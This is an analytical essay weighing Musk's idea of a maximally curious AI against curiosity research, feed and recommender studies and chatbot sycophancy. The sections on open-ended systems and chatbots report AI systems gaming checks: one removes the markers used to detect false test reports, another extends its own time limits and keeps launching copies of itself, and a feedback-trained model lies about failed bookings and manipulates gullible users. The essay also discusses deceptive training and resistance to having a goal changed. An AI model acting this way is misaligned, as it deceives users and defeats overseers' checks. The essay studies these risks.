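At a conference in 2009, replying to a talk by Schmidhuber, Yudkowsky gave the example of an AI that builds machines to turn a short number, called a seed, into a long stream of apparently random data and then reveal the seed. Suppose a machine produces a million bits from a 256-bit seed. Before the AI sees the seed, it has to store all million bits. Afterwards it needs only the seed and a short program, so it has found a simple explanation that saves nearly a million bits. A novelist might take a year to write a book of about five million bits, while the machines could repeat this process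 thousands of times a second.

Schmidhuber's formula partly blocks this trick because it rewards only improvement. An AI that had understood one machine would already know how to encode the output of the next, so it would have to keep inventing new kinds of puzzle to earn more reward. But mathematics has endless kinds of puzzle, and the AI could make them without help from people.

Musk's reply to Patel was that the AI would want variety as well as quantity, and that more copies of the same robot would add little. This is the best part of his case. To see how far it goes, suppose the AI scores each kind of thing by

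value = log₂(1 + number of that kind)

so that each doubling adds about one point. Eight billion people are worth 33 points. If there are already a trillion identical robots, eight billion more add about 0.01 points. Trading humanity for them would be a terrible bargain, as Musk says.

The same formula fails to protect people in two other ways. Patel suggested that the AI could make a million different kinds of robot. If it used humanity's resources to make a billion each of just eight new kinds, it would get about 239 points instead of the 33 it gets from humanity. And even if it preserved our species for the sake of variety, it would have little reason to keep each person alive. Eight million people are worth 23 points, so the AI could eliminate 999 people in every thousand and still have 70% of the value.

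A different formula would give different numbers, and the AI might have so many resources that it never bothered to make the trade. Musk notes that only about half a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so an AI that could collect the rest would lose very little by leaving Earth alone. But this protects people only if the AI has some reason to accept even a small loss. If it simply adds up interest, it will compare people with the best alternative use of Earth, however much it owns elsewhere.

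Alexander adds that the AI may be interested in the wrong things about people. Perhaps the way fingerprints form is the most complex and unpredictable thing about us, while our cooking follows predictably from a few taste receptors. An AI with that view might grow trillions of fingers in vats and feed everyone sludge. Most people would rather know why their neighbours are getting divorced than how many grains of sand are on the nearest beach, but there is no reason to think that every curious mind would share that preference.

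### How a curious mind treats its subjects

Alexander observes that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies is rarely good for the flies. Someone who wants to understand a thing may take it apart. A superintelligence might dissect a few thousand people, work out the general principles and study the rest by simulation. Alexander himself predicts that it would scan everyone, destroy the originals, run mostly crude simulations and later lose interest in those too.

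Interest can also run out. Scientists have sometimes built colonies of happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, then gone back to other experiments once they knew. An AI rewarded for learning would have the same reason to move on. Even if it found human flourishing fascinating for a thousand years, it might then find intelligent lizards more interesting.

Part of this objection has a good answer. Destroying people is irreversible, and a curious AI can't be sure what it will want to know later, so it has a reason to keep them even after it thinks it understands them. Museums keep specimens they haven't examined for much the same reason. A scan of people's brains and bodies wouldn't show what their great-grandchildren would do, and if there is no quicker way to work out the course of human history, the AI could learn that only by letting it happen.

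The AI could still let it happen inside a computer. A crude simulation would lose some of the detail the AI wanted. In an exact one, the simulated people might be conscious, and whether humanity had survived would be partly a philosophical question. An AI that cared only about what it learned would not care how that question was answered.

Schmidhuber has also given a reason for hope that doesn't depend on AIs being interested in us. In BCG's *Looking into the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, he says superintelligent AIs will mostly be interested in one another, as frogs are in frogs and politicians in politicians. People are cleverer than ants and not very interested in them, yet there are still enormous numbers of ants. This may well be comforting, but it contradicts the claim that AIs will protect us because we fascinate them. Ants survive on land nobody wants, but people pour concrete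 over them without malice when they want to build.

### Being kept

Musk pointed out that people have set aside protected areas for chimpanzees, and Patel asked whether this was the best humanity could hope for. Musk said that xAI's model, Grok, would want human civilization to expand. He said Iain Banks's Culture novels, in which people live in luxury among benevolent machines, come closest to depicting a good future.

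The history of chimpanzees suggests that being interesting to people does not keep an animal safe. In the 20th century, scientists infected chimpanzees with hepatitis and sent them into space because they resembled people so closely. The US National Institutes of Health stopped supporting invasive research on them in 2015, after years of ethical objections and an expert review that found most of it unnecessary. Concern for the chimpanzees' welfare helped end research that curiosity had started. Hunting and forest loss have also left wild chimpanzees endangered, despite reserves.

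Someone who wants to learn from people also has reasons to treat some of them badly. Alexander imagines an AI that lets half of humanity flourish and makes the other half suffer, as a control group. Shin recalls the 1967 story "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", in which a supercomputer has killed everyone except five people, whom it keeps alive to torture.

Wars and disasters are interesting too, both to readers of history and by the formulas. Suppose an AI values events it can't predict, and is 99% sure that a stable government will last the year. Finding out whether the government lasts would give the AI only 0.08 bits of information on average. If a civil war made the chances even, finding out would give it a full bit, so the AI would have a reason to start the war.

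Musk could answer that a thriving civilization would interest an AI more than a ruined one, because it produces more science, books and inventions. That is plausible, and an AI might agree. But it would then treat people well only as long as it learned more from their prosperity than from their misery, and nothing in its goal would keep it from mistreating them if that changed.

One of Musk's theories illustrates the problem. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, he suggested that we may be living in a simulation and that whoever runs it shuts down boring simulations. He inferred that the most interesting outcome is the most likely. If he is right, beings who value interest have preserved humanity but also allowed the Black Death and two world wars.

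Whether any of this counts as failure depends on what one hopes will survive. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026), Musk has suggested that spreading superintelligence beyond Earth could count as humanity's success. He also told Dwarkesh Patel that he is very pro-human and wants people to be "along for the ride". The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk* (2026), concludes that Musk no longer seems much concerned about whether humans survive, so long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent.

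### Agents that stare at static

Researchers have built simple curious agents for decades, so there is some evidence about how they behave. Schmidhuber describes the basic design in *Formal Theory of Creativity & Fun & Intrinsic Motivation (1990-2010)*. One part learns to predict what the agent will observe, and another chooses actions and earns a reward that depends on how the predictions turn out.

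The simplest reward for novelty is prediction error. An agent that seeks out whatever it predicts badly will explore a maze without any other reward, since it predicts unfamiliar corridors worse than familiar ones. But if the maze contains a television showing static, the agent can get stuck watching it, because the static remains unpredictable. Researchers call this the noisy TV problem.

Suppose the screen has 100 pixels, each randomly 0 or 1. The best guess for each pixel is 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 per pixel, or 25 for the whole screen, and this error never falls. Suppose also that a new corridor starts with an error of 60, which halves with each visit. The table compares a reward for error with a reward for learning progress, which is the fall in error from a visit.

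| Visit | Corridor, error | Television, error | Corridor, progress | Television, progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 25 | 30 | 0 |
| 2 | 30 | 25 | 15 | 0 |
| 3 | 15 | 25 | 7.5 | 0 |

By the third visit, an agent rewarded for prediction error gets more reward in front of the television, and it never has a reason to leave. Schmidhuber's later work instead rewards progress in learning, which leads the agent to ignore the television from the start.

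This problem has occurred in experiments. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (2018), Burda, Pathak and colleagues put a television in a simulated maze and let agents change the channel. The agents learned to reach the goal much more slowly, though some got there after long training.

Another experiment from the same year had a more worrying result. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching scenes unlike those it had seen before. It became very good at Montezuma's Revenge, a video game that earlier agents had struggled with because its points are so hard to find. Once the agent had collected all the points it knew how to get, it began jumping back and forth over a moving skull and slipping between laser gates. The researchers suggested that dangerous situations are hard to reach and survive, so they stay rare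 in the agent's experience and therefore novel. The agent risked only its own life in a game, and it had no concept of danger. But the reward for novelty still led it to repeat dangerous behavior, which nobody had intended.

### Asking what people find interesting

A reward for progress has its own weakness, because an agent can keep making progress on tasks that people would soon find dull. In a game, for example, it can learn to collect three sticks, then four, then five. To prevent this, a designer has to define what makes a new task interesting, and every formula that researchers have tried seems to reward some boring tasks too.

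Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) proposed a way round this in *OMNI* ("open-endedness via models of human notions of interestingness"). An open-ended system keeps producing new things without a fixed end point, as evolution and human culture seem to. OMNI gives a language model a list of the tasks an agent can already do and asks which of the remaining ones would be interesting to learn next. The model was trained on a vast amount of human writing, so it can recognize that collecting a fifth stick is much like collecting a fourth. The system then picks tasks that are interesting by this standard and at the right difficulty for the agent. In simulated worlds, agents trained this way learned more of the worthwhile tasks than agents guided by learning progress alone. A successor, *OMNI-EPIC* (2024), also has language models write the code for new simulated worlds and reject those too similar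 to earlier ones.

Schmidhuber's agents judge what is interesting by their own learning, whereas OMNI tries to use human taste, which rules out static and most of Yudkowsky's seed machines. It doesn't rule out shipwrecks or civil wars, since people find those interesting. OMNI also relies on a language model's guess at human taste, so an AI that pushed hard enough for a high score might find things that the model rates highly but people find boring.

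*Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) defines a system as open-ended for a particular observer if that observer keeps finding its products new and can keep learning from them. An AI could therefore be open-ended for itself long after its work had become meaningless to people. If designers require it to remain open-ended for human observers, it has to keep producing things that people can understand. This requirement is useful for safety but weak, because people can understand many things that harm them.

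### Open-ended systems and their safety

Some working systems already select for interestingness, at least when choosing projects. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that thinks up machine-learning experiments, rates each idea for interestingness, novelty and feasibility, runs the better ones and writes them up as papers. In one run, the system edited its code so that it kept launching new copies of itself. In others, when experiments ran past their time limit, it tried to extend the limit instead of speeding up the experiments. The researchers recommended running such systems in a sealed-off environment.

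The *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) is a coding agent that rewrites its own code. It keeps a varied archive of earlier versions, including some mediocre ones, because an unpromising version sometimes leads to a good one. The researchers tried to use it to stop an agent from falsely reporting that it had run software tests. One version got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect the false reports.

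Ordinary systems that maximise a score also exploit loopholes like this, so interestingness isn't to blame for these incidents, but open-endedness makes them harder to prevent. Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman argued in 2020 that designers face a conflict between control and creativity, because they want the system to surprise them but can't list in advance the surprises they would regret. *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about systems built on large language models, and calls for safety checks throughout a system's life because its behaviour may drift far from what the designers tested.

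### Giving an AI the goal

All this assumes that developers could make a superintelligence curious in the way they intend. Alexander thinks nobody knows how. Developers train an AI by rewarding some actions and discouraging others, and many different goals can produce the same rewarded actions.

Suppose xAI rewarded an AI whenever it acted curious. The AI might search for lost Mayan cities in Guatemala, send probes to the moons of Neptune, and pass every test. Its actual goal might be to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it could achieve that most easily by emptying the solar system, so that no atoms were left to locate. Or it might be curious only about things that already exist, and forbid people to have children because children would complicate what it was studying. Or it might value complexity and prefer random noise to people, which is a much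 larger version of the noisy TV problem.

Every goal faces this difficulty, as Alexander acknowledges, but he thinks curiosity is an unusually bad choice. Developers can practise making today's models follow instructions, because customers want that. It's less clear how a maximally curious AI would help with office work. An obedient AI could also help researchers solve the remaining safety problems, while a curious one might prefer to study insects. And if an obedient AI were told to be curious and began dissecting people, its owner could tell it to stop, whereas an AI whose basic goal was curiosity would have no reason to listen.

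The obvious drawback of Alexander's plan is that somebody gets to give the orders. Musk's proposal appeals to Alexander partly because it avoids making anyone a dictator, but he points out that Musk would still be choosing the AI's goal and could never take that choice back.

Musk also wanted to avoid moral training because he feared that teaching an AI to be good also teaches it what being bad would involve, so that a small push could make it bad. People call this the Waluigi effect. Alexander answered in 2023 that there was little evidence for it, since OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism without turning it into a Nazi. That answer looks weaker since *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), in which Betley, Tan and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o to write insecure code without telling the user. When asked unrelated questions, the model then sometimes praised Nazis or said that AIs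 should enslave humans. Musk's worry was therefore reasonable, but it doesn't justify making an AI curious instead of moral. As Alexander noted, if goals can flip, a curious AI could also flip to preferring what is dull, and might replace cities with moon dust.

On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Patel challenged Musk on truth-seeking, the other half of the plan, by arguing that Nazi Germany had excellent physicists, so a mind can be rigorous about nature and still serve terrible ends. Musk replied that many of them were trapped in the system, and that an AI that has to build working rockets can't deceive itself about physics. Patel answered that it could still deceive us. Musk agreed that engineers need tools for tracing an AI's mistakes and deception attempts to their source, and said xAI was working on them. Mowshowitz is sceptical of the company's commitment to safety, since its former safety team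 has left and Musk says safety is everyone's job there.

### Would a future without people at least be interesting?

Some people who expect AI to escape human control hope it will still do something worthwhile with the universe, such as building strange and wonderful civilizations, even if it kills us first. Yudkowsky has argued against this hope since at least 2009, when he published the essay "In Praise of Boredom".

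The essay begins with the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. In a simple example, an agent faces ten levers that pay out at different unknown rates, and it needs 100 pulls to judge each one. If it wants the largest total payout, it will spend 1,000 pulls finding the best lever and then pull only that one. Exploring takes up 0.1% of a million pulls but only 0.0001% of a billion, so the longer the agent's future, the larger the share of it spent repeating one choice.

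People get bored, so someone who has found their favourite song doesn't play only that song for the rest of their life. Yudkowsky argues that boredom isn't a consequence of being intelligent, because an efficient agent explores only as much as its goal requires, and most possible goals don't require variety. In his view, boredom is a particular human value that evolution happened to give us, and an AI will lack it unless somebody puts it there.

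This argument would not apply to an AI that valued the interesting for its own sake, because it would always want another lever. But it would still need our sense of which levers count as different. Two frames of static look alike to us even though half their pixels differ, and we can find two performances of *Hamlet* different even though they use the same words.

*Why No Interesting Unaligned Singularity?* records an exchange in which someone asked Yudkowsky whether there was any chance that an AI that had killed everyone would produce something people might have found amusing or cool. He said there was none, adding, "That's not how anything works." The post examines why he was so sure, even though an AI's goals might miss human values by only a little, and a near miss should be partly interesting.

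The post's answer is that training finds simple goals. Evolution selected animals for spreading their genes, but it couldn't give a reptile that goal, because a reptile has no concept of a gene. Instead, it gave animals simpler drives, such as the desire for sex, that were good enough at the time. Human values are complicated, so any goal close to them is too, and training will settle on a much simpler goal that performs equally well.

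Several readers disagreed. One argued that because developers will be aiming at human values, an AI that misses them should still end up close, just as a rocket that misses Mars usually ends up near it. Another answered that an AI might only pretend to have the right goals during training and afterwards pursue something unrelated. The first reader compared this to a rocket exploding on the launch pad, and said developers would probably take precautions.

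Another objection was that neural networks don't simply end up with the simplest goal. What they learn early affects what they learn later, so an AI could end up with a jumble of lasting values, as people do. Someone else suggested that human values may be less special than they look if they grew out of curiosity and the pursuit of power, which other minds might share. Evolution also produced humans, even though it has no interest in anything.

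That last objection is appealing, but we are biased judges. Evolution gave us both our way of life and our sense of what is interesting, so it would be surprising if we found ourselves dull. A civilization of AIs might find itself fascinating for the same reason. Whether it would fascinate us depends on how much its tastes overlapped with ours, and we can't learn that from the example of evolution.

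The objection about how networks learn is more damaging, because the post's confidence depends on training favoring simple goals. Language models also learn from human writing, unlike the reptiles that evolution produced, and OMNI works because some human taste comes through in that learning. This makes a partly interesting future more likely than Yudkowsky allows. But as one reader pointed out, "somewhat interesting" is a very low bar. Enormous structures around every star might look magnificent to us and contain nobody who was happy, or even conscious.

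Another reader asked why anyone should care whether the future is interesting if no people are left to be interested. The questioner replied that other beings might carry some of our values forward, and that a universe with a happy AI civilization would be better than an empty one. On that view, what matters is that somebody is there to enjoy it. A goal of interestingness doesn't guarantee that, since a machine could score highly for novelty without having any experiences.

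## How far evidence about feeds carries over to a powerful AI

Nobody has built a powerful AI that values interestingness for its own sake, so there is no record of how such a system treats people. Feeds do have a record, because they have pursued narrow targets among billions of real users. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe content recommendation as perhaps the clearest case of harm from a gap between what designers can specify and what they want. An argument from feeds to an interest-seeking AI might run as follows:

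1. Feeds that reward attention have done some harm.
2. They did it because their targets leave out people's welfare.
3. An AI that valued only interestingness would leave out welfare too.
4. The more strongly a system optimizes such a target, the worse the results are for people.

If all four claims hold, a powerful AI that valued only interestingness would do more harm than any feed has done.

Evidence suggests that feeds have done some harm, but most of the measured effects are small. For example, leaving Facebook improved people's mood only slightly.

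It is harder to say how much of the harm happened because the targets left out welfare. Some of it had nothing to do with ranking, since students' mental health fell when Facebook reached their colleges, before it had a news feed. Some may also have come from what the targets rewarded. X's feed gave a large weight to replies, and people often reply in order to argue, so posts that provoked people could rank higher. Leaving out welfare would not have that effect by itself. A feed that rewarded posts for using many vowels would also neglect welfare, but there is no reason to think it would make anyone angry. An AI that pursued only interestingness could both neglect welfare and favor harmful events, such as wars, because they are interesting.

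An AI that cared only about novelty and interest would leave out welfare almost by definition, but Musk wants an AI to care about truth and beauty as well. And if Besser is right that interesting experiences are good in themselves, an AI that aimed to interest people would be pursuing one part of their welfare. The argument would then depend mostly on what happens when a system optimizes one part of welfare very strongly.

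### Optimizing an incomplete target

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell studied this question mathematically. They describe the state of the world as a list of attributes, and people's utility rises with each one. Limited resources prevent all the attributes from rising together indefinitely. The designer gives a machine a target that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine keeps changing the world until its score on that target is as high as possible.

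If the machine settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its target will be at its lowest possible value. This is because if one of these attributes were above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on something in its target and get a higher score, so it would not yet have settled.

This need not be a disaster, since the lowest possible value might be tolerable. The main theorem says when it will be intolerable. Pick any level of utility, however low. The machine will end up at or below that level, whatever algorithm it uses, under three conditions:

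- Changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad for people. Formally, the set of states with C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u is compact for every u.
- At least one attribute missing from the target can fall far enough.
- Nobody stops the machine or changes its target.

Diminishing returns are the usual reason for the first condition to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's "sensitivity" as the utility it adds per unit of resources:

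sensitivity of attribute i = (∂U/∂sᵢ) / (∂C/∂sᵢ)

Under some technical assumptions, the condition holds if every attribute's sensitivity falls towards zero as the attribute grows. A machine that keeps adding to the same few attributes will eventually give up things people value highly for things they hardly value.

One example in the paper is a platform whose utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content variety and community wellbeing. The squares of the four cannot add up to more than 100, a cap that represents users' limited attention. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. Variety and wellbeing are hard to measure, so the designers leave them out of the objective. If the platform starts with plenty of both, optimizing the other two raises utility for a while and then lowers it. If neither variety nor wellbeing can go below zero,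 the platform ends with about 7.1 each of revenue and engagement, no variety or wellbeing, and a utility of about 14.

According to one reviewer's published summary of the theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (NeurIPS 2020), an optimal agent will do arbitrarily badly if some part of the space is arbitrarily bad. The meta-review mentions a concern about how well the results apply to real settings. That concern matters here because the size of the harm depends on how far the attributes the objective leaves out can fall. A feed's target doesn't include food, housing or physical safety, but a feed has little power over them, whereas an AI that ran a civilization could reduce them to almost nothing.

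### Why some novelty can help and too much can harm

A smaller example shows how the same goal can be good for people at first and bad for them later. Suppose a society puts a share x of its effort into interesting things and the rest into everything else, such as food, health and sleep. Both have diminishing returns:

welfare = √x + √(1 − x)

The table gives rounded values.

| Effort on interest (x) | Interest | Everything else | Welfare |
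|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.95 | 1.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

A society that puts a tenth of its effort into interest would be better off putting in more. Beyond half, more effort makes people worse off, although interest keeps rising. The last tenth of the effort raises interest by only 0.05 and lowers everything else by 0.32, but an AI that valued only interest would still put it in.

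The serendipity experiments fit the upper half of the table. They started with repetitive feeds, and a moderate amount of novelty brought people back more often. At YouTube, the number of daily users peaked at a middle setting. All the favourable results could therefore be right, and extreme novelty-seeking could still do harm. In the table, interest and welfare rise together between 0.1 and 0.5, so a designer who tested only that range would wrongly conclude that interest was an excellent target.

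The example is gentler than the theorem. Its worst outcome is only as bad as a life with no interest in it, because the value of everything else cannot fall below zero. But people can't live without food, however interesting their lives are. A formula that reflects this better is

welfare = log₂ x + log₂(1 − x)

The logarithmic version also peaks when x is one half, at −2. It falls to −3.5 when x is 0.9 and −6.7 when x is 0.99, and keeps falling without limit as x approaches 1. The square roots suit a feed, which can waste someone's evening but doesn't affect most of their life, while the logarithms are closer to an AI that controls the food supply.

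Giving an AI some concern for everything else would help a great deal. Suppose it maximized √x + w√(1 − x), where x is the share of its effort that goes to interest and w is the weight on everything else. It would then choose x = 1/(1 + w²). With a weight of one half, it would put 80% of its effort into interest, and people's welfare under the square-root formula would be 1.34, which is 95% of the maximum. But the extra term has to cover everything that people need. If Musk's AI valued truth, curiosity and beauty, the theorem would still apply to health.

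The example also assumes that interest is separate from everything else, which may be wrong. If a civilization has to thrive to be fascinating, as Musk hopes, maximizing interest would never push everything else to its minimum. The theorem can't establish whether Musk is right, because the trade-offs between attributes are among its assumptions.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also describe two ways to avoid the bad outcome. If the machine could keep every attribute missing from its target at its current level, any gain in its score would be a gain for people, but nobody can list all those attributes. People could also revise the target at regular intervals. This fails if the machine would destroy a great deal for a tiny gain, because it could do so before the first revision. If the machine wastes nothing, people can aim it at whatever they currently need most and change the target before pursuing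 it further would do more harm than good. In the example, they would stop it at one half. For this to work, the machine must not change the world faster than people can react, and it must let them change its target.

### Raising the score by changing people

The theorem assumes that people's wants stay the same, but a recommender can also raise its score by changing its users. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, give the example of a system that designers judge by how accurately it predicts clicks. Its accuracy can rise because it gets better at predicting or because its users become easier to predict.

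Researchers simulated a news recommender in which showing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Some change in the users was therefore certain, and the researchers tested whether a different training method would increase it. They trained 20 recommenders in parallel and, every ten steps, replaced the least accurate fifth with copies of the most accurate fifth. Accuracy rose faster than with ordinary training, but users' interests also changed faster and further. The user base usually ended up with only one type of user.

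Both methods had accuracy as their target. Krueger and colleagues say that an incentive can be present but hidden from a system, for instance when the system learns only from the next click. Selecting whole recommenders by their results exposed the incentive. The extra change in users appeared only among recommenders with more than 60% accuracy, which suggests that weak systems can't exploit the incentive. This toy model gives some support to the claim that stronger optimization makes things worse. It also means that knowing a system's target is not enough to predict how the system will pursue it.

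Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, simulated a recommender that planned further ahead than the next click. It showed each user 30 posts, choosing each one from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. The researchers assumed that seeing posts from the opposing side makes people keener on posts from their own. Suppose a left-wing user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of right-wing ones, and each right-wing post they see raises the first figure by 3 percentage points. Thirty left-wing posts would bring 12 clicks. Eight right-wing posts followed by 22 left-wing ones would bring about 15, because the user would by then be clicking on 64% of left-wing posts. A system that considered only the next click would never show this user the right-wing posts.

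The simulated recommender learned a polarizing strategy. It spent about a quarter of the session identifying the user's side, then mostly showed posts from the other side, and devoted the second half to the user's own side. It did not polarize the centrist, because doing so would not have increased its reward. A much cruder rule, which showed random posts for the first third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source, earned similar rewards. Still, the recommender learned the polarizing strategy each time the researchers retrained it.

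*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulated users who gradually adopted whatever preferences were easiest to satisfy, given what they expected to see. It compared a short-sighted recommender with one that maximized engagement over the long run. It then valued the items users chose in three ways: by their preferences at the time, by the preferences they started with, and by those they would have developed under random recommendations.

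| Recommender | Preferences at the time | Original preferences | Preferences after random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-run, with a penalty for changing preferences | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-run recommender had the most engaged users, but judged by their original preferences, what they chose had slightly negative value. The penalty fixed this but reduced engagement by about 30%. It would also discourage some good changes, such as coming to like opera and being glad of it.

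These three studies used simulated users, and the researchers designed each simulation so that changing those users would increase the algorithm's reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans assumed that posts from the other side polarize people, which looks doubtful because Facebook users who saw fewer posts from their own side and more from the other for three months became no more polarized. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences happens in practice. The later experiment on X found that a feed can shift opinions on current issues, but it doesn't show that the algorithm picked posts because they would shift opinions.

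A recommender and its users can change together, as happened on one real platform. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized experiment on a content moderation campaign meant to do social good. The campaign made the platform more engaging, and the change lasted after the campaign ended. According to the researchers, the recommender treated users' responses to the campaign as new information about their tastes and adjusted their feeds. The recommender didn't need a plan to produce this result, which nobody intended.

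An AI that aimed to interest people could exploit similar effects. If people forgot each evening what they had seen that day, the same things would be new to them in the morning, so the AI could raise a score based on novelty by damaging their memories. Unlike the simulated news recommender, an AI that wanted to learn about people for its own sake would gain nothing from making them predictable.

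### Chatbots that learn from approval

Chatbots are more like a powerful AI than feeds are, because they write their own replies and can adapt to what a person tells them. Developers train them partly on people's approval, which is a proxy for being helpful. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that the updated model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

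OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals. For this update, it added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made other changes, including to how the model used memory. The company believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is better evidence that an incomplete target causes harm than most research on feeds provides, because the behaviour got worse when the company changed the target. But OpenAI thinks each of the other changes may also have contributed.

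The company's tests had not clearly shown a problem. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that people in a trial preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it each day. The team in charge of ChatGPT's tone thought something was off, but the company relied on the trial results. The reporters also found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT over a longer period, three of whom died. These cases are alarming, but without a comparison group we can't tell from them how often the chatbot was the cause.

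An experiment gives firmer evidence that people can approve of a chatbot that gives them bad advice. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) first tested 11 leading models on posts from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided that the user was in the wrong, the models said the user was not at fault 51% of the time on average.

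The researchers then asked 800 people to discuss a real quarrel they'd had with either a sycophantic chatbot or a more critical one. On a seven-point scale, those who talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to apologize or make amends. They also rated its answers as better and trusted it more. The researchers measured intentions immediately after the conversation, so they don't know whether fewer people reconciled. Still, the study shows approval rising while a plausible part of welfare falls in real people, which simulations of recommenders could not show.

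*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) took a small language model that had already had safety training and rewarded it for positive ratings from users played by another language model. The model learned to tell users that a booking had succeeded when the booking tool had failed. In conversations that resembled therapy, it learned to encourage drug use and violence in users who would reward it for doing so.

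The model still learned to manipulate gullible users when they made up only 2% of all users. It recognized them from their descriptions and behaved properly with everyone else. Its scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often barely changed. Extra safety training and filters for harmful conversations helped in some cases but led to subtler manipulation in others. Most experiments on feeds report averages over all users, which would have hidden most of this harm.

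These studies concern approval, which is a different target from interest. Flattery is predictable, so an AI that tried to be interesting might flatter people less than ChatGPT did. But the studies also show more generally that a system can do better on its target while treating some people worse, and that finding carries over.

Choosing a better proxy may also be harder than it looks. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That would discourage flattery that people later regret. But in the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, the recommender with the longer horizon changed people's preferences the most, because it had time to benefit from the change. A model rewarded for satisfaction months later could earn that reward by being more helpful or by making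 people easier to satisfy.

### What limits the harm a feed can do

A feed can only choose among posts that people have written, although by rewarding furious posts it may encourage people to write more of them. A powerful AI could start a riot as well as show people a video of one, which makes it more dangerous than a feed with the same target. It could also do more good. A feed that has too few interesting and friendly posts may have to show hostile ones, while an AI could write better ones itself.

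Users can leave a feed. Many students felt trapped on TikTok because their friends were there, but they could still delete the app, and all of them spent part of the day doing something else. Being able to leave limits how much a feed can worsen someone's life, which partly explains the modest effects in the experiments. People could not leave an AI that ran their whole civilization, so the small effects of feeds are weak evidence that its effects would be small.

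Companies can also correct their mistakes. OpenAI began to withdraw the sycophantic update three days after finishing the release, and X says it changed the component that was spreading ragebait. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend this kind of repeated revision. The corrections were incomplete, though. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI went back to a March version that its chief executive, Sam Altman, also considered too sycophantic. Outside experts said that GPT-5, which replaced it in August 2025, was safer. By October, the head of ChatGPT was telling staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and a linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

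OpenAI could withdraw the update because the model could not resist, and it acted quickly because flattery is easy to notice and many users complained. A superintelligence that valued only interestingness would have a reason to resist any change to its goal, since a changed AI would pursue interestingness less. Feeds have therefore been safer than such an AI would be. If developers could still revise an AI's goal, however, the record of feeds and chatbots would be mildly encouraging. It suggests that people notice some bad targets before those targets do lasting damage, but may be slow to notice harm that users enjoy.

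The commercial purpose of feeds also makes them a poor guide. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2023) points out that in many cases optimizing content does not translate directly into revenue. A subscription service, for instance, needs people to keep their subscriptions, which is harder to optimize for than clicks. A company therefore has a reason to stop optimizing for a measure of engagement if doing so drives customers away. It also has a reason to keep people scrolling after they stop enjoying it, so that they see more advertisements. An AI that valued interestingness for its own sake would have neither reason. This removes one source of restraint, but also one source of harm, since the AI might never try to make anyone addicted to anything.

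A powerful AI would also understand people far better than a feed does. X's system has little information about a user beyond a record of their actions, and it can misclassify an angry reply as interest. A superintelligence would not make that mistake, so the harms that come from misreading people would probably shrink. But an AI could understand people without caring about them, and that understanding could help it manipulate them. The chatbot that learned to pick out gullible users was able to manipulate them in particular, whereas a model that couldn't identify them would have had to treat everyone alike.

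### An audience that has to be alive

Every commercial feed needs a living audience, whatever it rewards and however it affects its users. The fact that feeds have kept their audiences therefore doesn't show whether an interest-seeking AI would keep people alive, so it doesn't support Musk's hope that an AI would preserve humanity because people are interesting. Feeds also don't give Alexander an example of a curious system disposing of its subjects, because no feed could have gained by doing so.

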